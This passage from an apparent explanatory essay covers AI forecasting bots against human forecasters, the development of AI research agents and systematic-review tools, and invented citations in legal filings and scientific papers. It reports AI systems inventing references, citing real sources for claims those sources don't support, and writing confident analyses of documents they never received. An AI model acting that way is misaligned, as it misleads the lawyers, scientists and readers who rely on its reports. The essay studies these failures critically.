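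The comparison also leaves out the most valuable part of a scaffold. Metaculus calls its simple bots "non-scaffolded", but they search the news and combine five forecasts, and those two steps account for most of the improvement Halawi and colleagues got from their system. The nine months therefore measure the advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a basic one. The advantage over a model with no access to news is far larger, and waiting for a better model would not close that gap, because training data can't include news published after training.

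Bridgewater's ablations provide an independent check on Metaculus' estimate. The full system beat o3 off the shelf by 0.0145 on ForecastBench. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute measured the improvement of frontier models on that benchmark at 0.016 a year, after adjusting for difficulty. At that rate, the scaffold's advantage was equal to about eleven months of model improvement. On the harder market questions, the advantage was 0.0066, or about five months at the same rate. The adjusted and unadjusted scores aren't strictly comparable, and nobody has measured the yearly rate on the harder questions, but the range of five to eleven months is almost the same as Metaculus'.

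In the autumn 2025 survey, by contrast, the time that developers spent building their bots was almost unrelated to their scores, with a correlation of 0.08 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Makers of the top ten bots reported from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work. In spring 2026, seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists, according to Metaculus. A little effort still matters, since most developers who won nothing had spent very little time, and everyone who reported more than 80 hours won some money.

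Scaffolds do help, since the top bots clearly beat the simple ones, but the weak correlation suggests that the useful parts are widely known and easy to build, and that extra months of work add little. This is encouraging for the application lag. One person can get most of the advantage in a few weeks, so the difficulty of building a scaffold is unlikely to cause a long delay in forecasting. However, the survey covers only people who chose to enter a contest with prizes, and a bot that answers well-written questions is only part of a tool for a ministry or a company.

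These inputs allow a rough breakdown of the bots' gain on the Pros. Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team improved by 18.8 points. The two tournaments were about nine months apart, so better models should account for around 8 of those points. That leaves about 11 for better scaffolds, fixed bugs and luck. Luck could be a large part of it, since the interval around the Q2 2025 score alone is 17 points wide. The Pros' performance can also change, because they too use AI in their research. The figures are consistent with better models accounting for half the gain or much more.

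### Has the lead shrunk to six months?

Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2 July 2026) projected a score of 31 for the best systems, against 36 for the Pros. It extended Metaculus' trend line for simple bots to July and added the nine months for scaffolding. At 0.9 points a month, the best systems would need about six more months to match the Pros. Alexander wrote that several people in the field thought nine months underestimated the scaffolds' lead.

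They may have been right. The spring results, published on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), put the bot team close to the Pros several months before the date of Alexander's calculation. The team had the advantage of combining ten bots, but the best single bot also trailed the Pros by only 4.5 points. In May, Metaculus put the best model in a simple bot about 16 points behind. The difference between those two gaps would be worth about thirteen months. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so this is only a hint that nine months was low.

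By November 2026 Astral Codex Ten had published a smaller estimate of the gap. Alexander wrote that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The six months cited in July referred to the time until parity, not to this lag. He gives neither a method nor a source for the new estimate. At 0.9 points a month, a six-month lag would give the specialised systems a lead of 5.4 points, near the bottom of the range that Metaculus measured.

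A shrinking lead is plausible, because developers now train models to do the planning and searching that scaffolds once had to organise. But the tournaments up to spring 2026 suggest the opposite, since the simple bots fell from second place to outside the top ten within a year. The forecast for the end of the year is also earlier than Metaculus' own trend implies. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which tracks models with a standard prompt alongside the tournaments, it projected that these models would pass the Pros in mid-2027. Six months and nine months are too close for the inputs or the tournaments to settle which is right. Nine months is the better figure to use, with a range of about six to twelve, because others can check the calculation behind it.

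### The dispute over parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, drew more attention than any tournament. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Institute reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

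Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final answer. Except for that last step, Halawi and colleagues had built a similar system by 2024, but it did worse than an ordinary crowd. Cassi has refined the parts, and the two systems were tested on different questions. Still, Cassi's system rivals superforecasters with a similar design, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better models.

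"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The Institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. A test with few questions often misses a real difference. The Institute says the results fit parity better than superiority.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer newer questions. The Institute compares the two by adjusting statistically for question difficulty. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though research on forecasting teams has found that discussion makes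 people more accurate. Superforecasters working as they normally do would be harder for the AI systems to match.

The company also complains about the questions. One of the Institute's examples of a market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes superforecasters who had raised similar doubts in an earlier survey by the Institute. One pointed out that the benchmark tests several systems every two weeks, so some system is bound to beat the human score by chance eventually.

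The Institute had already acknowledged that the 2024 comparison grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects little from a repeat of the old design and would prefer an open contest in which both sides update their forecasts on questions from real decision makers. The open contest would be the better test, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome.

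Its most serious objection is that a system that copies market prices will look like a good forecaster without doing any forecasting. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the Institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, tested this on 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Seeing the price raised the score of the Institute's own simple models from 51.5 to 68.1 on its index, where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9.

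Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Cassi's lead over it was slightly larger, and copying prices alone would not have produced that lead. But the superforecasters had seen the prices too, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved, so Dominus can't say which of the two adds more beyond the price. The Institute told Dominus that these systems have tools and could look up the price on the day the forecasts are due, so it scores them against that price, which is harder to beat than the older one in the prompt.

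Part of a system's score on ForecastBench may therefore reflect the skill of the market traders whose prices it reads. A forecasting tool that works well there could do much worse on questions that no market covers, which are the ones where an organisation most needs its own tool. The Metaculus tournaments have less of this problem because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

### The Metaculus Cup

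Bots also compete directly with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. One of Metaculus' simple bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd out of 1,130. The gap between the two bots reflects the scaffold, any difference between their models, and luck.

In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It was the first time an AI had won. In early July, forecasters on Metaculus had given this a 15% chance.

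Luck can have a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten midway through the summer, and one of Preseen's successful bots had dropped to fortieth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to exhibition matches, even though the company had done well in it. The win therefore adds less than the headlines implied to the evidence already available from the spring and summer tournaments against the Pros. It also concerns events a few months away at most, and is little evidence of how well bots make conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if someone made a particular decision.

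The same forecaster attributes the bots' success more to diligence than to judgement. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian election board's website, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. Some start-ups also go beyond what a general model can find on the open web. Mantic, a British company, gives its system specialised datasets from behind paywalls, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which ones to use. Better models may soon search and cross-check without a scaffold, but someone will still have to arrange access to private data.

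## How did literature search assistants become research agents?

A forecasting bot searches the news to produce one number, while a research tool has to turn what it finds into an explanation. Builders have tried three main designs for research tools. Search assistants find papers and summarise each one. Cited-answer systems find relevant passages, write an answer from them and check the result. Research agents plan an investigation, search and read for many minutes, and write a long report.

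A language model could browse the web and cite its sources in 2021, three years before the first well-known research agents appeared. Builders could have shortened that wait with the models they had, but they couldn't have eliminated it, because some steps failed on weaker models.

### A model that browsed and cited in 2021

OpenAI gave the earliest full demonstration of a research agent in December 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Facebook researchers had connected a language model to a search engine some months earlier, but WebGPT also followed links, read pages and quoted from them.

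At each step, the software gives the model a short summary that includes the question and the text of the current page. The model outputs a command, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software carries out the command and writes a new summary, which is the model's only record of earlier steps. Once the model stops browsing, it receives the question and its saved quotations and writes an answer with references.

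GPT-3 could not do this without further training because it had never seen the browser's commands. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. People also compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times, and the team used most of these comparisons to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69% of the time.

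Nakano and colleagues believed that GPT-3 already had many of the underlying skills, including reading comprehension and combining sources into an answer. If so, the latent capability dates from GPT-3's publication in May 2020, and the elicitation lag was about nineteen months. OpenAI presented WebGPT as a prototype. The first widely used products of the same kind were Perplexity's answer engine, released in December 2022, and Microsoft's Bing chat, released in February 2023. The product lag was therefore twelve to fourteen months.

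Price was probably part of the reason. Before the 2022 cut, GPT-3 cost 6 cents per thousand tokens. If each attempt took 20 steps of 1,500 tokens, one attempt would have cost $1.80 and all 64 about $115. Bing's chat also ran on GPT-4, a much better model, so it was more than a 2021 capability turned into a product.

### From lists of papers to cited answers

Elicit and Consensus, the best-known early search assistants for scientists, started with a simpler design. The user typed a question, the tool searched for papers on the subject, and a language model summarised each paper's findings. The user still had to read the papers, decide which to trust and work out why they disagreed. A summary of an abstract also doesn't help when the answer appears only in the body of the paper.

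FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built PaperQA2 to find such answers. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, gave a language model four tools:

1. **Paper search** turns the question into keywords, collects candidate papers and splits them into passages.
2. **Evidence gathering** ranks the passages by similarity to the question. A language model then reads the top 30, summarises what each one contributes and scores its relevance.
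3. **Citation traversal** looks for more papers among those that cite the useful ones or that the useful ones cite.
4. **Answer generation** writes a reply from the best summaries.

The model decides which tool to use next, so it can search again if the first papers it finds are poor. A version that always used the tools in the same order was less accurate.

The team tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. They paid people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science to answer the same questions, with about a week and any online tools they liked. PaperQA2 got 66.0% of all the questions right and the people 67.7%, a difference well within chance. PaperQA2's advantage on this test was in declining to answer when it had too little evidence. It declined more often than the people did, and was right on 85.2% of the questions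 it answered, against 73.8% for them.

In a separate test, the team used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes, for an average of $4.48 each. Experts then graded 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia pages without knowing which was which. They found that the cited sources did not support 13.5% of the PaperQA2 statements and 24.9% of the Wikipedia statements.

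PaperQA2 also provides rare evidence about which models a research tool needs. Skarlinski and colleagues changed only the model that summarises passages. GPT-4 Turbo gave the best results. With GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the answers were worse than when the system skipped the summaries and used the raw passages. Other prompts might have worked better with the weaker models, but a team that built this system in 2022 would probably have found that its most important step made the answers worse.

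Two months later, a group led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which adds a round of self-criticism. It draws on 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages. The system retrieves the most relevant passages and drafts an answer, and the model then writes up to three criticisms of its draft. If a criticism identifies missing material, the system searches again before the model rewrites the answer. Finally, the model adds citations from the retrieved passages to claims that need a source and don't have one.

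Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by experts, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred OpenScholar running on GPT-4o to the experts' answers 70% of the time, but preferred GPT-4o on its own, which invented most of its references, only 32% of the time. The model was the same in both cases, so the scaffold accounts for the whole difference. They preferred a version with a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters, which the team had trained on the pipeline's own output, 51% of the time. The scientists were judging coverage and organisation as well as accuracy, and an hour is not long for a literature review. Still, OpenScholar came out six months after GPT-4o, and most of its quality came from parts that outsiders could build.

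### What a research agent does with a question

Google released Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI released a product with the same name on 2 February 2025. Google's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* describes an agent that drafts a research plan for the user to revise or approve, then searches repeatedly for a few minutes and writes a report with links. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives a running time of 5 to 30 minutes and describes reports that draw on hundreds of sources. PaperQA2, by comparison, averaged 1.26 searches and about 15 papers per question.

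A question from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, illustrates what the extra time is for. It asks which fruits in a 2008 painting, *Embroidery from Uzbekistan*, were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later served as a prop in the film *The Last Voyage*. The answer must list them clockwise as they appear in the painting. A successful agent works roughly like this:

1. It breaks the problem into parts: identify the ship, find the menu, find the painting, compare the two.
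2. It searches for the film and learns that the ship was the *Île de France*.
3. It can now search for the ship's menus, which was impossible before because the question doesn't name the ship. If it finds only menus from other years, it changes the search terms or tries an archive.
4. It finds an image of the painting and identifies the fruits.
5. It keeps the fruits that appear in both places and puts them in order.

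One search using the original question would be unlikely to find the menu. Each step depends on the one before, so a mistake about the ship would carry through to every later step. A report on, say, the effects of a new drug requires the same cycle of searching and reading, but there is no single answer to find, so the agent has to judge when it has read enough and which sources to include.

### How much came from training on browsing?

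PaperQA2 and OpenScholar use scaffolds built around general models to organise the work. OpenAI instead trained a version of o3, its newest reasoning model, to do much of the organising itself. It used reinforcement learning on tasks that required a browser and Python, and credits this training with teaching the model to plan, backtrack and change course. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called the product, Deep Research, an "extremely simple agent", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*.

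The cleanest test would run o3 in the same software with and without the browsing training, but OpenAI did not include that comparison in its launch results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, the new model scored 26.6% and its predecessor, o1, scored 9.1%. Only the new model could browse and run Python, so the difference combines the effects of the model, the training and the tools.

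Open reproductions provide better evidence. The day after the launch, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave themselves 24 hours to build an equivalent. They took a text-only browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, a Microsoft Research agent, and put them in a new scaffold. *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports the resulting agent's score on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set.

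| System | Correct on GAIA |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with no tools | under 7% |
| Hugging Face agent, actions written in JSON | 33% |
| Magentic-One | about 46% |
| Hugging Face agent, actions written as code | 55.15% |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | 63.64% |
| OpenAI deep research, one attempt | 67.36% |
| OpenAI deep research, most common answer of 64 | 72.57% |

The two Hugging Face results are the easiest to interpret because they differ only in how the model gave its instructions. Switching from JSON, a format for structured data, to short programs raised the score by 22 points. A program can combine several searches and store the results for later, and models are trained on a great deal of code.

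The 12-point gap between Hugging Face's agent and OpenAI's is harder to explain, because OpenAI had several advantages. It had o3, which outsiders could not yet use, the browsing training, probably a better browser, and far more than a day to work on its agent. The training could also have been worth more than 12 points. If OpenAI's scaffold really was extremely simple, the training may have made up for features that other teams had to write by hand, and o3 without the training might have scored below 55%.

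OpenAI's lead over the best earlier GAIA entry was less than 4 points, or about six questions. So a system almost as good at this kind of search already existed by early 2025, without OpenAI's new model. GAIA has weaknesses, though. OpenAI found that many of the benchmark's answers had leaked online, and blocked its agent from several websites. GAIA also asks for short facts, and a tool that finds facts well may still write poor reports. In an informal comparison of reports by Langfuse (2025), a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, OpenAI's product used more sources and followed up on its findings better than the open versions did, which Langfuse credited to o3 and its extra training.

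Reinforcement learning had done much less for WebGPT. Judges preferred a version with reinforcement learning to one trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. The figure rose to 68% when the model made 64 attempts and the best was kept. Combining the two methods added almost nothing. The weaker starting model is a likely reason, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen good investigations that the model already carries out some of the time. If so, the method for training models to browse existed in 2021 but was not very useful until the models improved.

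The scaffold also spread much faster than the training method. Hugging Face had a working scaffold within a day of OpenAI's launch. Ai2's *DR Tulu* (2025) presented an open method for training a model to write long research reports in November, nine months after the launch. Alibaba had by then also released an open model, Tongyi DeepResearch. McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* reports that its developers describe it as faster and cheaper than comparable agents.

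A scaffold that scores well after a day's work still needs more work to become a product. People who tried Hugging Face's public demonstration reported waiting about an hour in a queue and then getting an error message. In one case, the agent had gathered 419,624 tokens of text for a model that could accept 128,000. The queue and the overflow could both be fixed without better models.

### How well can AI do a systematic review?

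Systematic reviews provide a stricter test than benchmarks like GAIA. A systematic review collects every relevant study on a question using a method fixed in advance, and doctors and regulators rely on the results. Researchers search several databases, screen the records (sometimes tens of thousands), extract data from qualifying studies, assess each study's risk of bias, and combine the findings. In medicine this usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*.

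The most ambitious attempt to automate systematic reviews is otto-SR, from a team that includes Christian Cao of the University of Toronto. According to UBC Wiki, it uses general models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 for screening studies and o3-mini for extracting data. The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers on material from published reviews.

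| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping eligible studies (sensitivity) | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting ineligible studies (specificity) | the same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about 3 of the eligible studies and the people about 18, and each would let through around 200 ineligible ones. Missing studies is the more serious error because nobody will look at the rejected papers again, whereas someone will read the 200 extra papers and discard them.

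The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, partly because new studies had appeared since. Two people checked every discrepancy. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao reports that the work took two days and estimates that it would take people about 12 years.

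Cao describes this performance as "superhuman", but that depends a lot on which people otto-SR is compared with. According to Elicit, which now sells its own systematic review tool, pairs of human reviewers screen abstracts with 98% sensitivity but only 69% specificity. Those reviewers kept far more doubtful papers than the ones in the otto-SR study. The two sets of figures come from different reviews and possibly different stages of screening. If they are comparable, otto-SR has slightly lower sensitivity than Elicit's reviewers but much higher specificity, so it would save a lot of reading without finding more relevant papers.

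Justin Clark, who works on review automation at Bond University in Australia, had a different objection when the preprint first appeared. He complained that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review", according to the Nature report excerpted in Price's *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025). It did not design the review, search for studies, assess bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The team has since added bias assessment. The tool's ratings agreed closely with the reference ratings for randomised trials (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74). Clark expected tools that add new studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, and fully automatic reviews later.

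Other teams have had less success with extraction. The open-source system in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* used o3, a stronger model than otto-SR uses for extraction, but was 75.3% accurate on five new trials. It did worse on numbers than on text such as drug names. On another ten trials, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 96.3% after the developers adjusted their method without changing the prompting technique. Both samples are tiny, but the results suggest that accurate extraction depends heavily on careful engineering for each review.

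Searching may be the hardest part to automate, because much of the literature is behind paywalls. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, told The New Republic that AI tools give a "false sense that everything has been searched". The same question can also return different studies on different days, which undermines a method meant to be reproducible. otto-SR's validation largely avoided these problems because it started from records that a search had already found.

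The organisations that set standards for reviews have been cautious about AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), which also covers three partner organisations, holds reviewers responsible for any use of AI. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told The New Republic that there was not enough evidence for "a blanket roll-out for any of these tools". Cochrane also invited developers to submit tools and received 48 entries, according to slides published by the National Academies. It ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge first, ahead of otto-SR and Elicit, on criteria that included data protection and compatibility with its own software as well as validation.

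### Research agents in 2026

By 2026 research agents could use sources beyond the open web. In February, OpenAI let users connect deep research to other apps and data sources, restrict it to websites they trust, and interrupt it to redirect its work. This partly addresses Foster's complaint, provided the user already has access to the right databases. Elicit's tool can screen up to 40,000 records and attaches a supporting quotation to each decision.

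Google made its agent available to outside developers, so a small company can now build research into its own product without training a model. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes a version that runs on Gemini 3 Pro and has had more reinforcement learning on multi-step search. Google says it had already trained the original product's models to break a problem into smaller parts, so both companies now put planning into the model as well as the scaffold. With the new agent, Google released DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that measures how completely an agent covers a web research task.

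Benchmarks like this are better at measuring search than judgement. An agent that has to list every item meeting some condition can be scored against a known list. Two good reports on the same question may include different facts and emphasise different points, so a grader needs expertise and still has to decide what matters. The scientists in the OpenScholar study could grade 108 short answers, but the same method is slow and expensive for reports that draw on hundreds of sources. As of 2026, there is therefore good evidence that agents can find and screen material, but much less evidence on whether their long reports reach the right conclusions. When OpenAI launched deep research, it warned that the tool could struggle to tell authoritative sources from rumours and often conveyed uncertainty badly.

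### Which steps had to wait for better models?

| Step | What the tests found | Possible earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing and quoting | GPT-3 managed it after light training | Yes, at a high price |
| Screening abstracts | Llama 3.1, from 2024, kept at least 90% of eligible studies | Yes |
| Summarising evidence for a question | GPT-4 Turbo improved answers; GPT-3.5 Turbo made them worse | Probably not before GPT-4 |
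| Criticising a draft and searching again | GPT-4o improved greatly inside OpenScholar | Unclear, since nobody reported a test on much older models |
| Long investigations | Good scaffolds came close to OpenAI's trained agent on GAIA | In part |

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports how well language models screened studies for five reviews. Llama 3.1 found between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts, and cut the number of records left to read by 62% to 97%. Because Meta released the weights, this is close to the frozen-model test, and it shows that a model from July 2024 could already do most of the screening without any improvements from newer models. The choice of model still matters, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 missed between 11% and 23% of eligible studies.

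PaperQA2 appeared about ten months after GPT-4 Turbo, the model that made its summaries work. Its developers spent at least part of that time writing test questions and trying out designs, and a larger team might have finished sooner.

The lag was shortest where the developer of the model also built the tool. OpenAI sold deep research before releasing o3, which outside builders could not use until April 2025. Measured from the model's public release, the application lag for OpenAI's research agent was negative. But each report took so much computing power that in the first weeks only subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive individual plan had access, with up to 100 queries a month. Free users got five a month in April, after OpenAI had built a cheaper version on a smaller model.

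## Why must professionals still check what AI research tools produce?

A research agent can write a cited report in half an hour, but the lawyer, scientist or consultant who signs it is responsible for every statement in it. They need to know that each cited source exists and supports the claim attached to it. The newest models seldom invent sources, but AI tools still cite many real sources for claims that those sources don't support. Finding these errors takes time because someone has to read the sources. If checking takes more time than the tool saves, even a very capable model doesn't speed up the work.

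### How a model invents a reference

A model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting each word from the words before it. Its training text contained millions of references, and from them it learned which surnames, journals and title words go with a subject. This process doesn't check whether the work exists. A famous paper appears so often in the training text that the model usually gets the details right. For an obscure or very recent paper, the most likely next words may combine real names with a plausible title. Researchers call these invented references hallucinations.

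Researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they gave, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*. The rate rose steeply for recent years and reached almost 99% for references dated 2025, which the training text would have covered least. Legal citations are also easy to invent because they always have the same format, as Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these errors, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

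Retrieval reduces invented references because the tool searches first and puts the results in the prompt, so the model can copy titles and links from them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a set of 950 difficult opening questions, each with two follow-ups. On its research questions, web search cut the share of faulty references in answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 38.6% to 7%.

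But a model with search can still write a link from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. A link counted as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. By this measure, which is approximate because the archive is incomplete, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links.

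Of the two research agents in the study, Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Google's agent gave about 113 links per report, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system.

### Why a real source may not support the claim

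Search helps much less with content errors, in which the cited source does not support what the model attributes to it. On the same HalluHard questions, search cut Claude's content error rate from 83.9% to 29.5%.

One reason is that tools often show the model only a short extract from each source, and the model fills in the rest with plausible text. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested this with a small model. When the tool showed it 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the sources supported more of its claims. The longer extracts did not help the tool find the right sources, and it still missed about 60% of them.

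A source can also fail to load without warning, and the model may write about it anyway. In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) cites an OpenAI test in which o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. He argues that developers tolerate this because users complain about refusals and an invented answer looks like a success.

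Readers can't see these errors on the page. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 models and found that for 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked. For the leading models, more than 80% of the linked pages were also on the right subject. Yet the sources failed to support the claims nearly half the time. A 2023 audit of AI search engines, cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), found that only about half of the engines' sentences were fully supported. The studies used different tests, and newer systems make longer and more specific claims, so the systems may have improved in those three years despite the similar figures.

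*Beyond fabrication* describes a related problem in papers that AI agents write about their own experiments. An agent's records may contain thousands of results, and the same number can appear many times for different quantities. So a checker who finds a paper's number in the records still has to work out whether it measures what the paper claims.

### What happened in the courts

The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, lawyers for a client suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, in part because they had defended the fake citations instead of correcting them.

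Court decisions provide evidence that professionals still need to check what AI tools produce. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

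New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Lawyers have meanwhile used AI more, so errors per filing may have fallen faster than the case count. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year before.

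Part of the fall may still come from late reporting. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have added most of the other 254 after the year ended, and he will probably find more cases for the latest quarters too. The total is also a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI Hallucinations* (2026) points out that many errors go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every error they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search.

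Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) breaks down 3,609 errors in US filings. Invented citations made up 53%, false descriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The true share of false descriptions is probably higher, because a judge has to read the cited case to notice one, while a failed search is enough to reveal an invented case. People without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the cases.

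Large firms also make these mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, apologised to a judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). In Louisiana, a law clerk found false quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

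Specialist legal tools search databases of real decisions, but this doesn't prevent all errors. In a 2025 article, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that leading products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They tested earlier versions, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. HalluHard, from February 2026, also includes legal questions, and even the best system hallucinated in about 30% of cases across all subjects. That system was a general model answering deliberately hard questions, so the result doesn't show how often current legal products hallucinate.

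Courts have responded by making the person who files a document responsible for it. UNC Law Library reports that one US state changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Because the citations must be accurate, lawyers have to read the cases as well as confirm that they exist.

### Invented references in scientific papers

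Invented references have also passed expert reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They appeared in at least 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, the number of confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

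The largest audits differ on how many references are invented. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. They found 4,046 invented ones, and the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references and estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone.

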